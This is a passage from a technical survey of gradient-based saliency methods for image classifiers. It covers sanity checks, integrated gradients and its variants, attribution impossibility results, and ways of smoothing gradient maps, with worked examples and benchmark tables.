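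The reply establishes that the values integrated gradients produces depend on the model, at least for 50 images of digits. It is a weaker defence of the pictures, because people usually view maps with absolute values and rescaled brightness, and these can still show the object after randomisation. The final version of the study treats the gap between the signed and unsigned correlations as a warning about judging maps by eye. Sundararajan and Taly agree that more work is needed on how maps are displayed, and say they have not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy.

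### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network that responds only to visible strokes will give a map of the digit, and so will a trained one, because the digit is the right thing to highlight. The maps agree, so the method fails the test because of the images rather than a flaw in the method. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, have a milder version of the problem.

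The outcome of the test clearly depends on the task, which is enough for their argument. They call this confounding because the task determines both the trained model and the images, but the term isn't quite right, since their comparison already holds the image fixed.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the relevant part of the image differs from what a random network would highlight. In the first, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. In the second, some digits had a rectangle or a circle next to them, and one network learned to identify the digit while another learned to identify the addition. In the third, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label came from only one of them. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. For both guided backpropagation and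 the raw gradient, the example maps from the trained networks highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from the random networks' maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer either method.

This does not refute the earlier findings. These comparisons are all between different networks, and training on a task that requires ignoring the baboon can change the convolutional layers so that fewer baboon patches get through. The guided map would then lose the baboon even if it contained no information about the top layers. When Nie and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the class, the guided map barely changed. Guided backpropagation can show what a network has learned to filter out without showing why it prefers one class to another among the things it lets through.

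*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a similar reading, in which modified backpropagation maps represent the input information that enters the decision rather than scoring inputs by importance. It also notes that such maps have helped people find spurious correlations, which are cues that occur with the right label but aren't the reason for it. This is plausible if the cue affects the convolutional layers. But information can enter a decision without favouring the winning class, so under this interpretation a map does not necessarily show what supported that class, which is what most users of a class map care about.

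### What a pass or a failure means

A map that stays the same after part of the network is randomized contains no visible information about that part. Failing this randomization test is therefore informative, unless black pixels or a single obvious object explain the match. How much a failure matters depends on what the map is used for. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features can be predictive and there is no competing object, so a map that doesn't depend on the last layers may be good enough. Finding out why a network mistook a cat for a dog would require a map that does reflect those layers.

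Passing the tests shows much less, because a useless map can pass both. If the pixels of the raw gradient map were shuffled in a fixed random order, the result would be useless but would still change with the weights and labels as much as the original does. Yona and Greenfeld call the tests a necessary condition that may be too weak to separate the existing methods. The result can also depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate and name objects, and singled out one detector, EfficientDet-D0, as giving explanations that pass.

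In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still list failed sanity checks as the typical problem of modified backward rules. They trace such failures more generally to people using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That description fits guided backpropagation well, because its inventors wanted to see what a unit responds to. Anyone who wants to use it to explain a class can run a simpler check than either randomisation test by computing the map for each of two classes on an image that contains both objects, without changing the network. If the two maps match, neither can explain why the network chose one class over the other.

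## What does integrating gradients along a path add?

Integrated gradients runs the ordinary backward pass at many points between a reference input, such as a black image, and the actual image. It then divides the difference in score between these two inputs among the pixels, so its map shows contributions rather than sensitivities. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to deal with saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient at the input is zero.

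### Saturation

Their example is a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This equals $\min(x, 1)$, so the score rises with $x$ until $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, as in the first section's example of a score with a ceiling. SmoothGrad doesn't help here unless the noise is very strong. With a standard deviation of 0.2, only about three in ten million noisy copies land on the sloping part.

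Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the reference input 0 to the actual input 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of $2\times0.5=1$, which equals the whole change in the score.

For many features, with reference input $x'$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

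The number $\alpha$ is the position on a straight line from the reference to the input. If the reference is black, the images along the way are dimmed copies of the photograph. Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\frac km(x-x')\Big).$$

In the example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each step takes one backward pass.

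Saturation also occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a photograph is brightened from black. The output for the correct class rose early and barely changed over the rest of the path.

### Completeness

The attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference. To prove this, treat the score along the line as a function of one variable, $h(\alpha) = S_c(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$. By the chain rule,

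$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big).$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $h(1)-h(0)$, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x)-S_c(x').$$

A ReLU network has corners, but the line normally crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect an integral.

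Completeness helps the user choose the number of steps. The user adds up the attributions, compares the total with the difference in score, and uses more steps if they disagree. This checks only the total, so errors in individual pixels can cancel and go unnoticed.

The same proof works for any path from $x'$ to $x$, with each feature's rate of movement in place of $x_i-x'_i$, so completeness doesn't explain why the path should be straight. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. Two features should get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. They prove that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this for every function.

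They also argued that only path methods satisfy a short list of desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four new sets of properties that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

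These properties do not determine how to divide the credit in every case. For the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller feature along the entire line. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that switches features on one at a time and averages each one's effect over all orders, gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective.

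One property on their list is relevant to the modified backward rules of the previous section. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, even if their layers differ. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses ordinary gradients, which depend only on the function. DeepLIFT does not, although it also compares the input with a reference.

### Gradient times input and the photograph in the map

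With a single step and a black reference encoded as 0, the sum above reduces to

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which is gradient times input. This map is the crudest approximation to integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues note that, up to a scaling factor, the same product also comes out of one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score down the network in shares.

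In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), the single step is exact. Dimming the image scales every unit's input by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off. The gradient therefore stays constant all the way from black to the full image, and averaging it changes nothing. Any difference between the two maps of any ReLU network's score comes from its bias terms, which is also why the example of saturation needed one.

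An integrated gradients map can look sharp because of the averaged gradient or because of the factor $x_i-x'_i$. Suppose the averaged gradient is 2 everywhere in a region where a dark stripe of brightness 0.1 meets a bright one of 0.9. With a black reference, the attributions are 0.2 and 1.8, and the map shows a crisp edge. With a white reference, they are −1.8 and −0.2, so the dark stripe has the larger magnitude. In both cases the edge comes entirely from the photograph, because the averaged gradient is the same on both sides.

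The attributions are correct as contributions, but an edge in the map doesn't show that the network detects edges. Displaying the averaged gradient without the input-minus-baseline factor separates the effect of the gradient from the effect of the pixel values, but the map then no longer satisfies completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues displayed each attribution by scaling the brightness of the original pixel, which put the photograph into their pictures a second time. They judged that integrated gradients showed the distinctive features of objects better than gradient times input did. Both maps include the photograph, so the improvement must come from the averaging, although the evidence for it is a handful of images judged by eye.

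### The choice of reference input

A pixel that equals the reference always gets zero attribution, like the black pixels in the previous section. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate this with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference is also 0, blood sugar gets no attribution, even though that level would be fatal.

For images, they compared several references, each of which represents missing information differently:

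| Reference input | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour | Hides pixels of that colour |
| The valid image farthest from the photograph | Contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | Hides pixels that happen to match the noise |

A common remedy is to average the maps from a black and a white reference. For a linear score, this average equals the map from a mid-grey reference, so mid-grey pixels get zero attribution instead of black or white ones. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.2 and weight 3 has an attribution of 0.6 with the black reference and −2.4 with the white one. The average is −0.9, the same as with a mid-grey reference.

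Expected gradients, by Erion and colleagues, averages integrated gradients over many references, usually random training images. Its attributions add up to the score of the input minus the average score of the references. Pixels no longer get zero attribution just because they match the colour of a single reference, but the method needs more samples to converge. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), it also often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

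The references can also be noisy copies of the image, and Sturmfels and colleagues consider this version quite similar to SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. The formulas do look alike, but they measure different things. For a linear score with weights $w_i$, SmoothGrad times input gives $w_ix_i$. Expected gradients multiplies $w_i$ by the noise instead, which averages to zero, so every pixel gets zero. For a smooth score and weak noise, the attribution is about $-\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\partial^2S_c/\partial x_i^2$, which measures curvature and ignores the slope. (This leaves aside the clipping of noisy pixels to the valid range.)

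Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best reference, and later measurements support their caution. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well maps matched regions that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black reference and 0.689 with the average of two random ones. On retina scans, the black reference did better, scoring 0.833 against 0.791 for the random ones.

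An attribution explains why an input scores differently from a reference, so changing the reference changes what is being explained. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a baboon. With a black reference, the map emphasises light areas. With a greyscale copy as the reference, the two images differ only in colour, and the map emphasises the animal's pink face and bottom.

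### Why the map is still noisy

Averaging along the path removes the dependence on a single point, but integrated gradients maps still have specks outside the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace some of these specks to regions the path crosses. At each point on the path, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. This sum can be close to zero even when its terms are large, because positive and negative terms cancel.

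They found this pattern on a real image. Over the last 70% of the path, the score hardly changed but the gradient remained large. Gradients at different points on the path tended to be correlated, so the terms accumulated. They might have averaged out if the gradient had kept changing direction.

Suppose two background pixels each brighten from 0 to 1, and over the last 70% of the path their gradients are 5 and −5. Their attributions are 3.5 and −3.5. These sum to zero, so they don't affect the completeness check, but a map of absolute values shows two bright specks.

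These specks accurately reflect the network's behaviour on the dimmed images along the path, where changing either pixel alone would change the score. Calling them noise assumes that the user doesn't care about that behaviour, which is usually a fair assumption.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues choose the path to avoid large gradients. The ideal path would minimise the total absolute attribution, but finding it would require knowing the network's output everywhere. Guided Integrated Gradients approximates it greedily:

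1. Start at the reference input and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their values in the image, and add gradient times movement to their attributions.
4. Recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

The resulting path can stray far from the straight line, through images in which some pixels have reached their final values and others are still black. It can be up to $\sqrt N$ times as long as the straight line for $N$ input values, or 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. To keep the path closer to the straight line, the user can add anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. The steps also have to run one after another, because each depends on the previous one.

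Two small scores show what the method gains and loses. In both, the two features go from 0 to 1:

| Score | Integrated gradients | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+4x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ | 0.33, 0.67 | 1, 0 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| $x_1x_2+0.01x_2$ | 0.50, 0.51 | 0, 1.01 | 0.48, 0.53 |

In the score $x_1+4x_1(1-x_1)x_2$, the feature $x_2$ has no effect when $x_1$ is 0 or 1. Integrated gradients still gives $x_2$ two thirds of the credit, because the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ passes through intermediate values of $x_1$, where $x_2$ does matter. Guided Integrated Gradients changes $x_2$ first, while $x_1$ is 0 and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero, so it correctly gives $x_2$ no credit.

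Both features are needed for the score $x_1x_2+0.01x_2$. At the reference, $x_1$ has the slightly smaller gradient, so the guided path moves it first. Its gradient is zero throughout this move, so $x_2$ receives all the credit when it moves next. A difference of 0.01 between the gradients therefore determines which of the two necessary features disappears from the map. With 20 anchors, both results are close to those of integrated gradients, so the anchors remove the benefit of the guided path along with the error.

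The reported gains depend on the type of image. The following scores use a black reference and the same comparison with human markings as before:

| Map | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images (ResNet) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Raw gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
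| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Integrated gradients averaged with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |

On photographs, the guided path scores higher than the straight one, but averaging ordinary integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image helps more than changing the path. On the retina scans, the guided path without anchors scores lower than the edge detector. There were only 165 scans, but a fall from 0.833 to 0.619 is large. The fall may reflect the loss of small lesions, since Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser attributions suit these scans.

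The scores in the table measure agreement with people, and by that measure an edge detector that doesn't use the network beats integrated gradients on Open Images. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore also used the softmax information curve, which measures how quickly the class probability recovers as the highest-ranked regions of an image are revealed. Guided Integrated Gradients with 20 anchors scored higher than integrated gradients on all four networks they tried.

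However, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) later ran both methods on 11 ImageNet classifiers in *IDGI*, and the guided version scored lower on this curve for ten of them. They used a black reference and the released code's default settings, whereas the original test averaged a black and a white reference, so the guided version's advantage seems to depend on the set-up.

### Blur Integrated Gradients

Blur Integrated Gradients replaces the dimmed images with blurred ones. Xu and colleagues compute it as follows:

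1. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter, increasing the blur until nothing recognisable remains.
2. Go back from the most blurred image to the original. At each level, compute the gradient and multiply it by the change in each pixel from that level to the next.
3. Add up the products.

If $L_\alpha$ is the image at blur level $\alpha$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(L_\alpha)\;\frac{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

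The user no longer has to supply a reference, but the fully blurred image still acts as one, and the user still chooses the maximum blur strength.

The main argument for blurring is that it only removes detail. A path that starts from random noise can create shapes that are not in the photograph, and the network may respond to them. Xu and colleagues show such an artefact in a map of a starfish. For 50 images in each of 100 classes, they also recorded the last wrong label the network predicted along each path before it settled on the right one. They measured how close the two labels were in meaning by their distance in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 on the blur path and 9.17 on a path from noise, a statistically significant but small difference.

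Unlike the other methods in this section, the blur path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises something. The network's probability for a steel arch bridge rose mostly while the image was still quite blurred, with a filter width between 6 and 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, most of the rise came below 3 pixels, probably because telling dog breeds apart requires fine detail.

But a map made by blurring still contains traces of the photograph itself. As the blur changes, a pixel changes in proportion to the Laplacian, which is roughly the difference between the pixel and the average of its neighbours. Xu and colleagues note that the Laplacian is a standard edge detector. Blur Integrated Gradients therefore multiplies the gradient by edges, whereas integrated gradients multiplies it by brightness relative to the reference. In the middle of a large, uniform area, the edge factor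 is zero until the blur is wide enough to reach the border. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe their method as biased towards shape and integrated gradients as biased towards colour.

The blur method's measured improvement was modest. On 9,684 ImageNet images, it scored 0.738 for agreement with boxes drawn around the objects, compared with 0.710 for integrated gradients with a black reference. Averaging a black and a white reference gave 0.729, and Grad-CAM scored 0.742. On 141 retina scans, the blur method and integrated gradients with a black reference scored nearly the same, at 0.831 and 0.828.

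### IDGI

IDGI, short for Important Direction Gradient Integration, keeps the path of any of these methods and changes how each step divides the credit. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of a step and $d$ the change in score over the step. Yang and colleagues give feature $i$ the amount

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_k g_k^2}\,d$$

and add these amounts up along the path. The shares are those of the squared gradient, which the third section derived for a small move in the steepest direction.

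If a step has gradient $g=(3,1)$ and both features rise by 1, the score rises by 4. Integrated gradients attributes 3 to the first feature and 1 to the second. These are shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the same shares that absolute gradient values give. IDGI's shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so it attributes 3.6 and 0.4.

To justify this, Yang and colleagues split the movement (1, 1) into a part along the gradient, (1.2, 0.4), and a part at right angles to it, (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying the second part by the gradient gives contributions of −0.6 and 0.6, which sum to zero. They regard this part as noise because it does not change the score, so they drop it.

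The sum is indeed zero, but the dropped part carries the information about which features moved. Other steps make this clearer:

| Gradient | Movement | Change in score | Integrated gradients | IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 3, 1 | 3.6, 0.4 |
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 3, −1 | 1.8, 0.2 |

When only the second feature moves, it causes the whole change in score, yet IDGI gives 90% of the credit to the first. When the second feature lowers the score, IDGI still gives it a positive value. IDGI satisfies completeness, but its attributions are squared sensitivities, weighted by how much the score changes at each step, rather than contributions in the investor's sense described in the first section.

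That weighting probably explains why the maps are cleaner. Integrated gradients adds large terms of opposite sign even over the flat part of the path, where the score hardly changes. IDGI multiplies the shares from those steps by nearly zero. IDGI also has no factor $x_i-x'_i$, so black pixels can receive nonzero attributions even with a black reference.

Yang and colleagues applied IDGI to the straight, guided and blur paths on 11 ImageNet classifiers, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified images for each. It improved every score they reported. On Inception V3, agreement with the marked objects rose from 0.679 to 0.811 for the straight path, from 0.664 to 0.799 for the guided path and from 0.696 to 0.790 for the blur path. Scores also improved in tests that restore the highest-ranked pixels to a blank or blurred image, so the improvement isn't limited to matching human markings. However,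 those tests depend on the ranking of pixels and would not reveal an attribution with the wrong sign or size.

*Strengthening Interpretability* (2024), an independent study, confirmed most of IDGI's gains for MobileNetV2 and the ResNet family but found exceptions for some of the underlying methods. It also found IDGI more sensitive to step size, but reports that IDGI made the maps depend more on the class, a dependence that guided backpropagation maps lack.

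### A limit on complete methods

A complete attribution accounts for the change in score between the reference and the input. Users often want to know other things, such as what would happen if a feature changed slightly from its current value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, using the attributions to answer such questions is no better than guessing.

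A single feature is enough to see why. Let the reference be 0 and the input 2, and compare these two models:

$$f_A(x) = 0.5x, \qquad f_B(x) = 1.5x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But at the input the slope of $f_A$ is 0.5 and the slope of $f_B$ is −0.5, so the raw gradient distinguishes them. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score. Any rule for guessing the direction from the attribution, even a random one, must treat the two models alike, so its chance of being right about one equals its chance of being wrong about the other.

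Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features using a property they call linearity. If a score is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution should be what it would get from its own function alone. One can then hide a model like $f_B$ in any feature without changing the attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies linearity, and so does SHAP, a popular method derived from the Shapley value.

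Guided Integrated Gradients also has this property, because in a sum of separate functions a feature's attribution depends only on where the feature starts and ends, not on the path between. IDGI lacks it, since it assigns 3.6 and 0.4 for the score $3x_1+x_2$. The theorem therefore does not cover IDGI, but IDGI is complete and still fails on $f_A$ and $f_B$.

The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with suitable behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models.

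The result describes the worst case. Training may rarely produce anything like $f_B$, and a user who knows this could do better than guess. Bilodeau and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by showing that these methods can also fail on average over a family of polynomial models. They also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. How often an attribution misleads still depends on the model, and no general theorem can establish that for a particular network.

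Integrated gradients was never meant to describe local changes, so the theorem is best read as a warning against confusing contribution with sensitivity. This confusion occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Integrated gradients also gives an attribution of zero when the score rises between the reference and the input and then falls back to its starting level, even though the score is steep at the input.

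The theorem concerns only what users can infer from complete and linear methods. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement among methods unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to their description. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. That result concerns different models that fit the same data equally well, so it is a separate reason for caution.

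Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly, which they found can outperform more complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark in an X-ray, one can alter the watermark many times and record how the prediction changes. This is practical for a few suspected features, but someone has to suspect the watermark first. A saliency map can help people form that suspicion, though it can't confirm it.

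## Does the noise come from the network, and can it be removed there?

Guided backpropagation, path integration and averaging over noisy copies of the input change only how the map is calculated, not the trained network. If some of the speckle comes from the network's layers or its training, one could instead filter out what the layers add or make the network smoother. But a smoother network computes a different function, so its map may not describe the original network.

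### Patterns from pooling and strides

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that max-pooling breaks up the gradient, as the first section suggested it might. In a two-by-two window with values 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.48, max-pooling sends the whole gradient back to the first position, while average-pooling would send a quarter to each. Max-pooling over many such windows leaves one dot per window, even where the image is almost flat.

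A strided convolution, which moves its filter more than one pixel at a time, also leaves a pattern in the gradient. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row in steps of two, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels in between fall under one. If all the weights and incoming signals equal 1, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the values 4, 2 and 1 form a regular grid.

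Muzellec and colleagues measured such patterns with a Fourier transform, which separates a map into its spatial frequencies. They compared a trained ResNet-50, an untrained one, and one with average-pooling in place of max-pooling and strided convolutions. High-frequency content jumped at each downsampling step in both the trained and untrained networks, and by similar amounts. The average-pooling network had much less of it, though some remained. VGG-16 gave similar results, and moving its pooling window one pixel at a time also reduced the high frequencies. So part of the speckle comes from the architecture and has little to do with what the network learned.

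This doesn't make the gradient wrong. In the window above, the maximum really does ignore tiny changes to the last three values. Spreading the gradient evenly over the window gives better predictions for some changes and worse ones for others:

| Change to the window | Actual change in the maximum | Raw gradient predicts | Evenly spread gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first value by 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
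| Lower the first value by 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Lower all four values by 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues propose a remedy called FORGrad, which takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes all frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back. Unlike SmoothGrad, it mixes neighbouring pixels of the map, so it would blur away most of the noise in the linear classifier's map.

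The filtered gradient still gives the original network's exact response to tiny changes in the image that contain no fine detail. Muzellec and colleagues also argue that the deleted frequencies are uninformative, because the filtered gradient predicted the score at altered images almost as well as the full gradient did. But that result depends on the alterations. The deleted frequencies have no effect on the prediction when a change varies smoothly across the picture, and only the full gradient is right when the change is tiny and finely detailed.

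The cut-off is chosen separately for each network and attribution method, by trying a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet images and keeping the one with the highest average faithfulness score. This score is the result of an insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image, minus the result of a deletion test, which removes them from the photograph. Both tests track the class probability. For gradient times input on a ResNet, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. The finest pattern that survives this filter repeats about every 22 pixels. That is not much finer than Grad-CAM's 32-pixel blocks, so the filter removes most of the detail that distinguishes a gradient map from a coarse one.

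On a separate set of 1,280 images, the faithfulness scores before and after filtering were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
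| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. Most scores rose, and some rose a lot on ResNet-50. The best method on ResNet-50, RISE, scored 0.41. It hides random parts of the image and records the network's output. This took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 seconds for filtered SmoothGrad and under one second for the filtered raw gradient.

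The gains in the table are harder to interpret than they look, because the cut-off was chosen to maximise the same score used to measure them. Using new images guards against overfitting to particular photographs but not against tuning the map to the test. In a variant of the test that replaces missing pixels with random noise, SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. The raw gradient kept its gain, but all of it came from insertion, which rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while deletion got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09 (lower is better). A plausible reason for the insertion gain is that a coherent patch shows the network a recognisable part of the object, while the same number of scattered pixels does not.

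Muzellec and colleagues checked whether the score rewards smoothness itself. Random blobs scored −0.02 and random scattered pixels 0.04, so a smooth map in the wrong place doesn't score higher. The control doesn't show whether smoothness raises the score of a map that is already in roughly the right place. Another measure, the correlation between the attributions of random groups of pixels and the drop in score when those pixels are removed, barely changed, from 0.40 before filtering the raw gradient to 0.39 after. They discount this measure because it favours scattered maps, giving 0.31 to random pixels and 0.14 to random blobs.

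### Noise in the weights

NoiseGrad, by Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), adds noise to the network instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1, computes a map, and averages the maps from several such networks. As with SmoothGrad, the result is the gradient of an average score, so NoiseGrad explains the perturbed networks as a group.

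As a rule of thumb, the user raises the noise level until accuracy has lost about 5% of its margin over chance. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy has a margin of 80 points, so the target is 86%. This rule is easier to justify than a fixed percentage of the pixel range because it limits how far the noisy copies of the network may depart from the original.

Weight noise and input noise smooth the score differently. For the single ReLU at $x=-0.1$, input noise of 0.2 gave a smoothed gradient of 0.31. Weight noise of 0.2 leaves the gradient at practically zero, because the weight almost always stays positive, and multiplying −0.1 by a positive number never activates the unit.

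Bykov and colleagues tested both methods, and a combination called FusionGrad, on 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs. The background had no connection with the label, so a good map should highlight the digit:

| Method | Attribution on the digit | Faithfulness | Sensitivity to input changes (lower is better) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
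| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

The maps became much more stable, but faithfulness rose by at most 0.03, well below its standard deviation across images of about 0.15. All three kinds of averaging made the maps less sparse. NoiseGrad also takes more computation than SmoothGrad because a network usually has more weights than an image has pixels.

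### Smooth activations

A cheaper option is to round off the corners of the ReLUs. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, replace each ReLU with a softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta z}),$$

but only while computing the map. The trained weights stay the same and the original network still makes the prediction. A large $\beta$ gives almost a ReLU and a small one gives a gentle bend. They found that values around 1 worked well.

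They were concerned with security, and altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly so that its map looked like the map of a cat, while the network's output hardly changed. This worked for six attribution methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map. They also prove a bound for two images with the same score. If the gradient does not come too close to zero, the normalised gradient differs between the images by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between them along the surface of equal score, where $C$ depends on the weights. In a ReLU network the corresponding bound is infinite.

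For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that softplus gives exactly the same gradient as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies, if the noise has a bell-shaped distribution close to a Gaussian. At $x=-0.1$, softplus with $\beta=8.7$, which corresponds to noise of about 0.2, gives a gradient of 0.30, while SmoothGrad gives 0.31. In deeper networks, the two methods' results only look similar. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

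The map now belongs to a substitute network. The small network from the first section, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows what that can mean:

| Activation | Gradient at (0.52, 0.54) | Gradient at (0.55, 0.53) | Rise in score from (0.52, 0.54) to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | 1.88 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | (0.84, 1.74) | (0.83, 1.93) | 1.78 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | (0.53, 1.52) | (0.53, 1.54) | 1.17 |

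With $\beta=1$, the two nearby points have almost the same saliency map, but the substitute underestimates the rise in the original's score by more than a third. With $\beta=10$, the maps differ a little more, but the substitute matches the original much more closely. A stable map is therefore not evidence that the substitute matches the original well.

Training a network with softplus from the start avoids the mismatch. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends smoother activations because softplus has a second derivative of at most $\beta/4$, which limits how fast the gradient can change if the weights stay the same size. But a network with $\beta=1$ can learn weights ten times as large in one layer and a tenth as large in the next, which makes it behave exactly as if $\beta$ were 10.

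### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

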